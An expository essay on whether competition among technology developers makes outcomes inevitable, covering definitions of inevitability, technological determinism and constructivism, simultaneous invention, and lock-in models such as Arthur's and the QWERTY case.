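# Is Long-Run Competition Among Technology Developers Inevitable?

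## What it means to call a competitive outcome inevitable

Companies, laboratories and states that develop technology compete for customers, money, skilled people and military strength. Some writers hold that nobody chooses the course of this competition. They argue that new technologies arrive no matter who works on them, that rivals must adopt them or lose ground, and that over a long enough time whatever wins displaces what people would have preferred. Others reply that people make technologies, that societies have rejected some, and that institutions can change what it takes to win. The dispute draws on history, economics, philosophy and the sociology of technology, and more people have begun to read about it because of the development of artificial intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "inevitable", a word people use in several senses without saying which.

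In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the outcome that worries the first group an "evolutionary future", in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farming produced more food from a given area than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land, and the foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers. Nobody could have chosen this for humanity, since Stone Age people had no way of deciding anything together on that scale. But the claim that the outcome was inevitable needs much more support than the claim that nobody chose it.

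### Determinism and inevitability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes later. This definition concerns what follows from a single starting point. To call an outcome inevitable is to claim that it would have come about even if things had begun somewhat differently.

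*Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) uses the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 to show how inevitability differs from determinism. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the exact state of the world that morning fixed the First World War. Yet the war was not inevitable if some slight difference would have left the archduke alive and Europe at peace. Now consider the case where pure chance decided whether the bullet struck, but the rivalries of the great powers would have produced a general war within a few years either way. The war is then inevitable, even though the laws leave the assassination open.

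On Bouterse's account, whether an outcome is inevitable depends on whether possible histories converge on it or diverge. In *Historical contingency*, Ben-Menahem (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree, so that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. On either account, we can ask how firmly competition holds societies to a path without first settling whether physics is deterministic or whether people have free will.

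Inevitable events come about through people who want things and act on them. This differs from fatalism, the belief that an event will happen no matter what anyone does, which hardly anyone in this debate holds. An outcome can also be contingent without being random or beyond explanation. Bouterse points to Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of Robert Boyle's experimental science in seventeenth-century England. Shapin and Schaffer deny that Boyle's victory over his critics was inevitable, yet devote a whole book to explaining it by the allies he had. They argue that the victory depended on a political setting that could have been different, and not on nature alone.

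### Three things a claim of inevitability has to state

In the rest of this report, an outcome is *inevitable* if it would occur within a stated time from nearly all of a stated set of alternative starting points. It is *contingent* if a different feasible choice or accident would have changed it. Borderline outcomes can meet both definitions, which matters to anyone who could prevent them. For example, an outcome might occur from nineteen of twenty starting points even though one feasible decision would have prevented it.

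The definition requires an outcome (O), a set of alternatives (A) and a time limit (T). Each alternative in A has a weight based on how feasible it was, and the weights add up to 1. p(O, A, T) is the total weight of the alternatives from which O occurs by T. To call O inevitable is to claim that p is close to 1. Nobody can compute p for a real historical case, but the notation shows how much the answer can depend on the choice of O, A and T, even when the history is the same.

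Describing an outcome more vaguely can raise p but not lower it, because more histories satisfy the description. In *The Possibilities of History*, Nolan asks what would have followed if Abraham Lincoln had escaped assassination in 1865. The United States would plausibly still have existed in 1990, but there is no good answer to who would have been president, because equally good accounts of what would have happened differ on this. Similarly, someone who says that "advanced weapons" were inevitable may not be disagreeing with someone who says that the hydrogen bomb was not.

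The set of alternatives causes more trouble because speakers often leave it unstated. Beardsley (1971), in *Inevitability in History*, examined the claim that the Tet offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities in early 1968, made the start of an American withdrawal inevitable. He proposed that the claim means that after the offensive, and because of it, no action within the power of anyone opposed to withdrawal would have prevented it. It cannot mean that nothing at all could have done so, since an accident that wiped out the United States would have. He then noted that whether an outcome was inevitable depends on which actions one counts. A historian who calls an election result inevitable is probably considering how people might have voted and leaving out the possibility of assassination. Restricting the set to lawful or customary actions makes history look more inevitable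 than it was.

For competition, the equivalent question is whose actions count. "No single company could stop this technology" covers only companies acting alone. "No agreement among governments could stop it" covers far more and needs far more evidence, yet people easily move from the first claim to the second. A further question is how far-fetched an alternative can be and still count. Nolan treats feasibility as a matter of degree: Rudolf Hess had almost no chance of success when he flew to Britain in 1941 to propose an arrangement against the Soviet Union, while a pact of that kind in 1936 was also unlikely, but perhaps less so. Almost nothing is inevitable if A includes every logically possible treaty, and almost everything is if A includes only what the people in charge were already inclined to do.

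Finally, a claim that an outcome is inevitable needs to specify a date. Beardsley granted that opponents of the withdrawal could have delayed or slowed it, even if they could not have prevented it. If the outcome is "this will have happened by T", a later T can only raise p, so a claim with no date is very easy to defend.

A technology's arrival, its timing and its form can each be called inevitable, and neural networks, the trained mathematical models behind current AI, illustrate all three claims. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind argued that the central insights came well before they had much effect, because computing power cost too much. Once it became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have made the breakthrough before long. That is a decent argument that useful neural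 networks would appear at some point. It also supports a weaker claim about timing, that they would arrive within a certain window, though not in a particular year. It does not support the claim that they would take their present form, in which a few companies train very large general-purpose models and sell access to them, because cheap computing is compatible with other arrangements. Dafoe was also reasoning from the general shape of one case and did not measure how wide the window was.

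Inevitability can be relative without being arbitrary, just as speed is relative to a frame of reference but can still be measured. *Historical Necessity* (Northcott, 2026) gives some support to readers who suspect that a notion with so many blanks is merely subjective. It argues that necessity is relative and belongs to historical explanations, not to history itself. But *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning* (Ben-Menahem, 2016) argues that claims about what would have happened are objective even though they depend on the description used, so evidence can count for or against them.

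Calling an outcome inevitable in Beardsley's sense means denying an indefinite number of statements of the form "if they had done this, it would not have happened". One well-supported statement of that form is enough to refute the claim, but evidence for even one is hard to find. People also seem inclined to see whatever happened as bound to happen. Nolan cites experiments in which thinking about earlier points of divergence made people judge outcomes less inevitable, but concedes that calling the original judgements biased already assumes that much of history could have gone differently.

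### The argument in four links

In this report, *competition* means any situation in which actors seek something scarce, so that one actor's gain tends to leave less for the others. A *race* is a competition in which each developer gains by being first and is therefore tempted to cut precautions. Two bakeries on the same street compete without racing. *Selection* happens when some practices, organisations or values grow at the expense of others because they gain or keep more resources. Nobody has to intend it, and it can go on for centuries among communities that hardly know they are rivals, as may have happened between farmers and foragers.

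The case for an inevitable competitive future then runs as follows.

1. Discoveries come whoever looks for them, so no developer can keep a technology out of the world by declining to work on it.
2. Competition makes rivals adopt whatever gives an advantage.
3. Nothing ends the competition.
4. Competition that continues long enough replaces values that are costly to hold with whatever wins.

The first link belongs to a family of views called technological determinism. Dafoe stated the second in reply to the old saying that technology merely opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through." A group that adopts a useful technology gains on the others, which must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. On the third link, Assadi names three things that could stop the process: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage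 so large that a community can safely ignore its rivals. The fourth link introduces the loss, which is called value erosion when it is large and lasting.

Each link can hold or fail independently of the others. A discovery may be inevitable even if nobody is compelled to use it. Assadi observes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, apparently at some cost to their own economies, though he acknowledges that the example is controversial. Conversely, an invention might come about purely by luck, yet every rival might have to copy it once one of them has it. Competitive pressure might drive adoption for centuries, then stop doing so when the rivals reach a settlement they can enforce. And competition might never end but do little harm, if preserving what people care about puts competitors at little disadvantage or helps them win. Assadi does not count all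 competition as a loss of control, because people set up markets and elections on purpose and a chosen future could include both.

The fourth link may not depend on the first. Assadi suggests that rapid technological change now shields societies from selection, because a practice that gives an advantage at one level of technology may stop doing so at the next before it has had time to spread. If invention slowed down, selection would have longer to work. Technological stagnation would then contribute more to the erosion of values than unstoppable discovery would, so an argument against technological determinism would not resolve the worry that values will erode.

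Stating the time horizon is especially important here because a longer horizon makes some links more likely and others less likely. Over a thousand years, it is easier to believe that someone will make a given discovery, but harder to believe that nothing will interrupt the competition. An argument that assumes a long horizon for the first link and a short one for the third is inconsistent. Modest doubts about each link also add up. Someone who gives each of the four links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance, which is far too low to call the outcome inevitable but high enough to be a concern.

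### Why the answer matters for action

Dafoe takes structure seriously mainly because effort to change a fixed outcome is wasted, and people could have put it into something else. He says a system can sometimes fully counteract people's efforts, so history is not simply the sum of those efforts. In his own field, for example, researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements to steer a model's behaviour. Dafoe guesses that without them it might have come two years later, when there was market demand for it.

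Even when an outcome is inevitable, a delay of two years may matter. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates how good or bad a state of affairs is per unit of time, how long it lasts, and how much of its value depends on a particular decision. Suppose a decision brings about a state that lasts a thousand years, and without that decision the state would have begun ten years later and ended at the same date. If the state's value per year is constant, only about 1% of its total value is due to the decision. The decision still matters a great deal if something irreversible happens in those ten years. The order in which technologies arrive can also remain open when each is certain to arrive. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which people could in principle have invented before the car and had ready when cars began to spread.

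The opposite mistake is to call an outcome inevitable when people could still prevent it. Dafoe reports that some critics object to describing artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) as certain to come, because they say this deprives citizens of the power to imagine something else. Dotson (2015) places his own work among studies of how people come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory or unavoidable. Such a belief can be self-fulfilling. If every developer expects the others to go ahead whatever it does, each has less reason to hold back or negotiate, and all of them go ahead. Such an outcome may fail Beardsley's test completely, because people could have prevented it but didn't act, thinking it would be useless.

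## Definitions of technological determinism and the constructivist reply

Technological determinism is a family of views that emphasize how much technology develops by its own logic and how much it shapes society. A person can accept either claim without the other. For example, someone might think that inventions follow their own course but societies are free to choose how to use them, or that investors and governments decide which machines get built but those machines then shape how people work and live. Only the first claim bears directly on whether a developer can prevent a technology from being developed by declining to work on it. Writers have combined the two claims in different ways, and critics have often attacked a combination that the supposed determinists did not hold.

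### Marx and the hand-mill

The modern debate starts from Karl Marx's 1847 remark that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. Taken alone, the remark suggests that machines produce ruling classes. By the 1970s most commentators, including most Marxists, denied that Marx had meant this. Shaw (1979), in *The Handmill Gives You the Feudal Lord*, argued that he more or less had, and that his admirers were weakening the theory because they thought determinism was obviously false.

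On Shaw's reading, the theory concerns "productive forces", which include tools, raw materials, and people's capacity to work, including their skill and knowledge. People use these forces within relations of production. These include work relations, the ways people must cooperate for production to happen at all, and ownership relations, which determine who controls the tools and the product.

As the productive forces grow, the existing relations of production begin to stop people from making full use of them, and economic trouble and discontent follow. People change these relations because they do not want to give up what they have gained. The class that prevails has both an interest in the new arrangement and the power to bring it about.

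Shaw concedes that Marx only hinted at why the development of productive forces should determine a society's institutions. For this claim to be true, productive forces would have to grow over the long run under most social orders, and people would have to care enough about output to remake their institutions for its sake. Each level of productive power would also have to suit only a narrow range of institutions, which is the hardest condition to establish.

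In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) examined Marx's remark by asking whether technologies arrive in a fixed order and how a given technology affects the society that has it. He believed that the order is broadly fixed, and that a technology requires a certain kind of workforce and supervision. Medieval craftsmen could work at home, at hours that varied with the season, whereas a steam-powered factory needed people on site whenever the machinery ran and managers to coordinate them.

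Heilbroner was much less sure that technology settles who owns the factory. The Soviet Union called itself socialist but had a technical base like that of old-fashioned capitalism, so he thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written of the industrial manager. In Shaw's terms, technology seems to constrain work relations more tightly than ownership relations. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Soviet planners had imported American factory designs, so the two countries were not independent trials. Heilbroner also passed on a warning against crediting machines with too much. Engineers had said that the typewriter brought women into offices, but Japan had women office workers with almost no help from typewriters.

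He settled for what William James had called "soft determinism", and limited even that to one period of history. He argued that technology looks like an impersonal force in market societies, and in socialist ones that aim to maximise production, where new techniques keep appearing and the institutions for controlling them are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology. His determinism therefore describes societies that lack adequate institutions for controlling technology, and he did not argue that they were impossible to build.

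### Technology out of control

Other writers used stronger language. Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the idea that technology has slipped out of human control, and the French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote of "la technique", roughly the pursuit of the most efficient method in every part of life. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe says Ellul believed that people do choose, but under pressure to meet the requirements of technique.

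Dotson thinks Ellul and Winner held that technology runs on its own because societies have dropped every consideration except efficiency, profit and similar notions of progress, and have left the remaining decisions to engineers, firms and markets. He thinks the many readers who took them to mean that machines follow laws of their own misread them. The view he attributes to them could be true only if the people who make the decisions weigh nothing else and nobody with other values can overrule them.

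Dotson gives the example of American farming in the mid-twentieth century, when people used the word "agribusiness" to present large, centralised farms as the natural next stage, and so to justify government efforts to create them. If that belief was needed to bring these farms about, they were contingent, however unavoidable they seemed to farmers at the time.

In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the various doctrines into three senses:

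- In the *normative* sense, technology escapes control because a society has adopted efficiency as its only standard. Bimber put Ellul and Winner here.
- In the *nomological* or law-like sense, technology develops according to natural laws and forces predictable changes on every society, whatever its culture.
- In the *unintended consequences* sense, technology escapes control because nobody foresees its effects.

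Bimber thought that only the law-like sense should be called technological determinism, because normative accounts make a society's values the real cause and consequences that nobody can foresee are a poor basis for claiming a fixed course. He also denied that Marx was a determinist in this sense, since Marx held that human wants drive the growth of the productive forces. Shaw gives human beings an equally large role in Marx's theory but still calls it determinist, so the two disagree partly about what "determinist" means.

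For the law-like version of technological determinism to be true, any two societies with the same technology would have to end up with the same institutions, and nothing about a society could alter which technologies came next. Dotson doubts that anyone outside the popular media believes this.

Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?* (co-edited with Leo Marx), divides determinism more loosely into hard and soft forms. Hard determinists hold that technology itself causes change and that this change is inescapable. Soft determinists treat technology as a strong influence alongside economic, political and cultural ones. Soft determinism requires only that societies would have developed differently without the technology, which almost no historian would deny. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, similarly argue that technological and social determinism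 form a continuum. This describes most authors more fairly than a division into two camps. But whether an outcome is inevitable depends on how strong technology's influence is, which the label "soft" does not specify.

### The bicycle

Social constructivists hold that social groups, their interests and their interpretations settle what a technology becomes. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, took the approach from the sociology of science, where some researchers had adopted a rule of symmetry, which says that a sociologist should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Under this rule, a sociologist cannot say that physicists came to believe in X-rays because X-rays exist, but that some physicists believed in N-rays, which turned out not to exist, because of wishful thinking. For machines, the rule means that "it worked better"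 cannot explain why a design succeeded, because people first had to agree on what counts as working.

Pinch and Bijker's main example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing. Their method begins by identifying the groups that gave the machine a distinct meaning. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists bicycle producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling. Young men liked the Ordinary because it was fast and took nerve to ride. Women had to manage it in long skirts, and older men were afraid of being thrown over the front wheel. Pinch and Bijker concluded that the same physical object was in effect two machines, a daring one that succeeded and a dangerous one that failed. Each problem also had more than one possible solution. Designers could change the bicycle to accommodate skirts,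 or people could change their minds about women wearing trousers.

For some years many bicycle designs competed. Lawson's Bicyclette of 1879 had a chain to the rear wheel and looks in hindsight like the direct ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it sold badly. The air-filled tyre then helped settle the competition. Its promoters offered it as a cure for vibration, which troubled riders of low-wheeled bicycles but didn't bother sporting cyclists. Spectators laughed at the tyre when it first appeared on a racing track, but it then beat everything else. For racers, the tyre now solved a different problem, how to go faster, and before long no serious racer would ride without it.

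Constructivists call this settling of a dispute "closure". *The social construction of technology* states that designing stops because the relevant groups accept that the machine works for them, not because it works in some objective sense. Closure can also be rhetorical, as when a manufacturer simply advertises that its bicycle is safe and enough buyers stop worrying.

The bicycle case refutes a simple story in which each model was a step towards the next and engineers just followed technical logic. It also shows that historians can mistake the winning design's later reputation for the cause of its success. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the bicycle could have taken a different form. For that, we would need reason to think the high wheel would have survived if there had been more young men, or if women had been less interested in cycling.

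The history of the bicycle offers some evidence that its design depended little on which social group prevailed. Before chain drives, cyclists needed a large wheel to travel further with each turn of the pedals. A chain with suitable gearing gave the same result with small wheels, so the height no longer served a purpose. People who wanted safety and people who wanted speed began with different standards but ended with much the same machine. Racing also put tyres in competition, because cyclists who kept the old ones lost. A constructivist can fairly answer that speed mattered only because these people had taken up racing, but their decision to race did not determine which tyre was faster.

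The bicycle case also covers only one consumer product over about twenty years, and no group risked its independence by choosing the wrong design. Pinch and Bijker's method starts with the groups that discuss a machine and the meanings they give it. It works well for finding disagreements over design, but it will probably miss a pressure that builds over a century without anyone describing it.

### Dafoe's four kinds

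Dafoe began his doctoral work at Cornell, in a department known for constructivism. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls colleagues telling him that determinism was a straw man no serious person defended. In a 2015 article, he argued that "technological determinism" is mainly a term scholars use to dismiss certain claims about technology. If he is right, the term's bad reputation is poor evidence against those claims.

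Usage also differs between fields. In *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, Walton (2019) notes that military historians have mostly avoided the term, although soldiers and political leaders often treat new weapons as transformative.

Dafoe proposed to use "technological determinism" for views that give technology relatively more independence and influence, and he distinguished four kinds. One is "technological politics", the pursuit of political aims through design. For example, governments built the straight boulevards of Paris partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. This counts as determinism only if the design keeps shaping behaviour after its makers have gone, but the design still began with somebody's choice and could have been different.

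The term "technological momentum" comes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, who argued that a young technological system is open to social influence. As it grows, it acquires investments, trained staff and dependent industries, until it shapes society more than society shapes it. For example, it is now hard to give American cities that spread out around the car a dense, walkable centre. Momentum makes an outcome hard to reverse, but not inevitable. If early decisions set the system's course, different ones would have led to a different outcome, which is called path dependence. Dafoe suspects that people overstate such cases, and that the technology that won was often the more practical one from the start. Where he is right, early investment in an alternative such as the electric car would have changed less than its supporters think.

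The "unintended consequences" kind of technological determinism requires only that the effects of technology are large and hard to foresee. The direction of history then follows neither a structure nor anyone's plan. For example, people who burned coal to drive steam engines did not mean to warm the climate. Such effects are a good reason to doubt that people are in control, but if anything they count against inevitability, because a slightly different set of inventions would have had different unforeseen effects.

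Dafoe's last kind consists of long "technological trends". Transport has become faster, buildings taller and materials more durable, and the number of transistors on a chip has grown at a steady exponential rate, known as Moore's law. These trends best fit the argument about long-run competition because they seem to continue regardless of who is involved. But chip companies used Moore's law as a target when they planned their investments, so the trend may have been regular partly because they worked to meet that target.

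### Ripples and tides

Dafoe noticed that scholars who study technology through interviews and records of particular decisions tend to reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study it over centuries tend to reach determinist ones. He argues that both can be right at their own scale. In his analogy, some scientists study how wind makes ripples on water, and others study the waves made by thrown rocks. A traveller then reports that, everywhere she has been, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The other scientists would be wrong to dismiss her report because she can't explain how the Moon does this, or because they have never seen the Moon's effect in a ripple.

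The pattern Dafoe noticed concerns scholars, and it would appear even if one camp were mistaken. Interviews are good at finding choices and bad at finding slow pressures, while statistics covering several centuries are the reverse. Whether free choice at a small scale can coexist with fixed outcomes at a large scale depends on what fixes those outcomes.

Sometimes determinists and constructivists can both be right only because the large-scale description is vaguer. "Transport became faster" is true of histories with railways and of histories with canals and airships, much as the United States could have survived to 1990 with other people as president. In such cases the determinist has not discovered a force driving the change, and people may still have had a choice about everything they cared about.

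Averaging is a more substantial answer. Suppose 10,000 people each choose independently between two designs and are equally likely to pick either one. The share who choose a given design will be between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. The total is therefore almost fixed even though nobody's choice is constrained.

The result depends on them choosing independently, but people who choose technologies often copy each other. A standard model of copying is an urn with one red and one blue ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. After thousands of draws the share of red balls hardly changes, but it is equally likely to have settled anywhere between 0% and 100%, and the first few draws strongly affect where it settles. The large-scale outcome is stable but contingent, so large scale alone does not make an outcome inevitable.

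Tides are different because something keeps pulling the water back into the pattern. Dafoe suggests that military and economic competition plays this role in history. He thinks it eventually forces communities to change if their choices put them at too great a disadvantage. Small-scale freedom would then be real but temporary. He cites Hughes's account of electricity in Britain, where local power stations suited people's preference for local democracy and survived until a war made them too costly.

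We can roughly test for a pull of this kind by looking at what happens after a disturbance. Dafoe points out that the German and Japanese economies returned to their pre-war paths soon after the devastation of the Second World War. We would expect this if something were restoring the trend. However, both countries had kept much of their knowledge and many of their skilled workers, and both received outside help. Their recovery is also evidence about total output, and it provides little evidence about whether a society that had chosen a different technology would have had to return to the usual one.

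The analogy is also misleading about control, because ripples cannot move the Moon, whereas competitive pressure consists of what other people do. A community acting alone may be unable to resist that pressure, but it can weaken if enough communities change course together.

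## Whether the same technologies would have been invented anyway

Even if many communities agree to leave a technology alone, someone outside the agreement may still invent it. The argument that long-run competition is inevitable begins with the claim that someone always will. Supporters point out that different people have often made the same invention independently at about the same time. This is fairly good evidence that important technologies arrive sooner or later, but weaker evidence about when they arrive and what form they take.

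### Simultaneous inventions

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both described a telephone in 1876. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Given the railway and the electric motor, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010).

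Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected more than 260 cases by 1961. He went further, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton thought these single discoveries would have been multiples if one scientist hadn't finished first. Scientists care a great deal about being first because they expect rivals to beat them, and once one of them publishes, the others have little reason to continue. This is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because any single discovery can be counted as a multiple that was cut short.

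Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Their attention depends partly on what they choose to study and what their patrons will fund. Merton's claim therefore implies that no single investigator can hold back a discovery that many are seeking, but not that the discovery would come if most of them stopped.

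Heilbroner added that inventions depend on earlier ones. An ancient Greek could build a steam-driven toy, but a useful steam engine had to wait until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately. Such prerequisites explain why many inventions could not have come much earlier, but not why an invention should come soon after it becomes possible. According to the writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the scientific and technical ingredients for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them.

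Some entries on the 1922 list are simultaneous only in a loose sense. Ogburn and Thomas credited a principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about eighteen centuries apart. They also included Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he published in the 1860s and three botanists rediscovered in 1900. Mendel's case is good evidence that biologists would have found the laws of heredity without him, but that it could have taken them another thirty-five years.

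It is also hard to establish that inventors worked independently. Neither Charles Darwin nor Alfred Wallace copied the theory of natural selection from the other, but Kelly notes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that both arrived at it after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Their agreement suggests that someone would have proposed the theory without Darwin, but it is much weaker evidence that someone would have done so without Malthus, or without the scientific societies and journals that both men relied on. Simultaneous invention therefore supports the claim that an invention would have appeared without one of its inventors, but gives little support to the claim that it would have appeared without the influences they shared.

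### How often someone else was close behind

Famous cases show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* therefore looks at studies that cover a whole field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had anticipated their work at least once, but only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, rivals anticipate about 2.5% of projects. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure they find in a shared database, usually before they publish, and more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of those proteins. Clancy estimates that the rate for American patents is only about 0.02%.

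Clancy then worked out what these rates imply for an idea that its discoverer abandons. If there is a constant 2–3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years. If the annual chance is 10%, this falls to 12%. The higher rate may be more realistic for important problems, because they attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge would survive the loss of individual discoverers, but that many of its branches and twigs would not. He worries most about ideas that turn out to be unexpectedly important, since few people look for them.

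In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter looked only at important inventions, taking about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline for 1800 to 1970. He found that more than one person had made a serious attempt or described a workable idea for 105 of them, and that 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success. These shares varied little between kinds of invention. Potter suspects that Clancy's worry is exaggerated because the sample includes some inventions whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, but he calls this weak evidence.

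Potter's figures depend on what he counts as the same invention. He counted a 1926 patent by Julius Lilienfeld as an earlier version of the transistor, although Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of his day. He also tried to leave out copies, such as the vulcanised rubber that Thomas Hancock developed after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he admits that he often could not tell whether an invention was a copy. Even with fairly generous criteria, he found no second effort for about 85 of the 190 inventions. This is hard to reconcile with Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Lemley adds that the exceptions often come from accidents or experimental errors. If so, accidental inventions are the most likely to have been contingent, because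 nobody else was looking for them.

### A model of chance discoveries

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone could produce the pattern Merton had found. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each grasping one apple at random on a tree with a thousand apples. The probability that nobody grasps a given apple is (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. Another 37% of the apples end up in exactly one hand, and the remaining 26% in two or more.

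The apples stand for possible inventions and the hands for successful inventors. If successes come independently and there are m of them per invention on average, the probability of exactly k successes is approximately

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. When m = 1, we would expect a thousand possible inventions to include about 184 with two inventors, 61 with three and 15 with four. Merton's collection had 179, 51 and 17. In *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in how many inventors each multiple had, both in Merton's collection and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He later analysed 579 multiples and found more support for chance than for the theory that discoveries express the spirit of the age.

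Ogburn and Thomas had taken independent inventions of the same thing as a sign that invention was close to certain. But in Price's model, the process that produces these duplicates also leaves more than a third of possible inventions unmade, at least for a while. Simonton concluded that technical progress is largely indeterminate.

The 37% figure applies to a period long enough to average one success per invention. If people keep trying at the same rate for three such periods, m rises to 3 and the share of inventions that nobody has made falls to e^(−3), or 5%. An invention is therefore much more certain to be made eventually than by a particular date. If each period lasts twenty years, half of all inventions are made within fourteen years, but one in twenty takes more than sixty.

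The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much difference a developer makes by declining to work on a technology. Suppose ten equally productive groups together average one success per period. If one withdraws, the average falls to 0.9, and the expected wait for the first success rises from 1 period to about 1.11. If there are only two groups and one withdraws, the expected wait doubles. The withdrawal does not prevent the invention in either case, as long as someone else keeps trying.

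These results depend on how many possible inventions nobody made, which nobody can observe because a list of multiples leaves them out. Suppose Price's tree had another thousand apples on branches that no one reached for. The numbers of doubles and triples would stay the same, but the share of untouched apples would rise from 37% to 68%. Inventions also differ in difficulty. If half of them average 1.8 successes per period and the other half 0.2, the overall average is still one, but 28% remain unmade after three periods, compared with 5% if all were equally difficult. But better tools and more researchers could raise the success rate over time and shorten the wait.

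### Two technologies that improve with use

Even if people are sure to invent a technology, there may be more than one way to build it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how chance could decide between the alternatives. Snarkmarket's *Path-Dependence, Increasing Returns, and Technological Competition* (2009) quotes his starting observation that as more people adopt a complex technology, they gain experience with it and improve it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

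In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Each person is equally likely to be of type R, which prefers A, or type S, which prefers B. Everyone also gains from choosing what many others have already chosen. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, the payoffs might be as follows.

| Type of adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
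|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + n_A | 7 + n_B |
| S | 7 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

An S-type adopter will choose A over B when 7 + n_A is greater than 10 + n_B, which happens when A is more than three adopters ahead. Likewise, an R-type adopter will choose B over A when B is more than three ahead. Until then, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves up or down by one at random. Once either technology is four ahead, both types choose it and its lead can only grow, which is called lock-in.

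Suppose the first eight people arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R. A's lead is 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, then 4, with six people using A and two using B. The next S would get 13 from A and 12 from B, so chooses A, as does everyone after that. If the Rs and Ss had been swapped, B would have taken the market.

Either A or B is certain to lead by four eventually, which takes 16 adoptions on average with these numbers. If they start level, each has a 50% chance of winning. One extra early user raises A's chance to 62.5%, and two raise it to 75%. Without increasing returns, there would be no lock-in, and random arrivals would leave each with about half the market.

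Arthur also showed that people can get stuck with the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user, and its value rises by 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. Everyone chooses A, because nobody gains from being the first to use B. If people had adopted B instead, it would have been as good as A after 30 adoptions, and after 100 it would have been worth 34, compared with 20 for A. This outcome doesn't depend on chance, so it would occur every time. A technology can therefore be inevitable, given how people choose, and still be worse than an alternative they could have had.

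In the model, chance can decide which technology wins only under certain conditions. If both types of adopter had preferred A at the start, A would have won every time unless B had a head start. Adopters in the model also look only at past choices, and nobody owns either technology. In a real market, a company that owned B and expected it to improve could pay people to use it early. Lock-in by chance is therefore most likely when the options are close in quality, or when people disagree about which is better and nobody stands to profit from correcting a mistake.

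### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The standard English keyboard layout dates from the typewriters of the 1870s, whose type bars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. David argued that the layout was meant to reduce these jams. Typists then learned it because employers had machines with that layout, and employers bought those machines because typists knew it. Later machines did not jam in the same way, but the layout stayed. August Dvorak patented another layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

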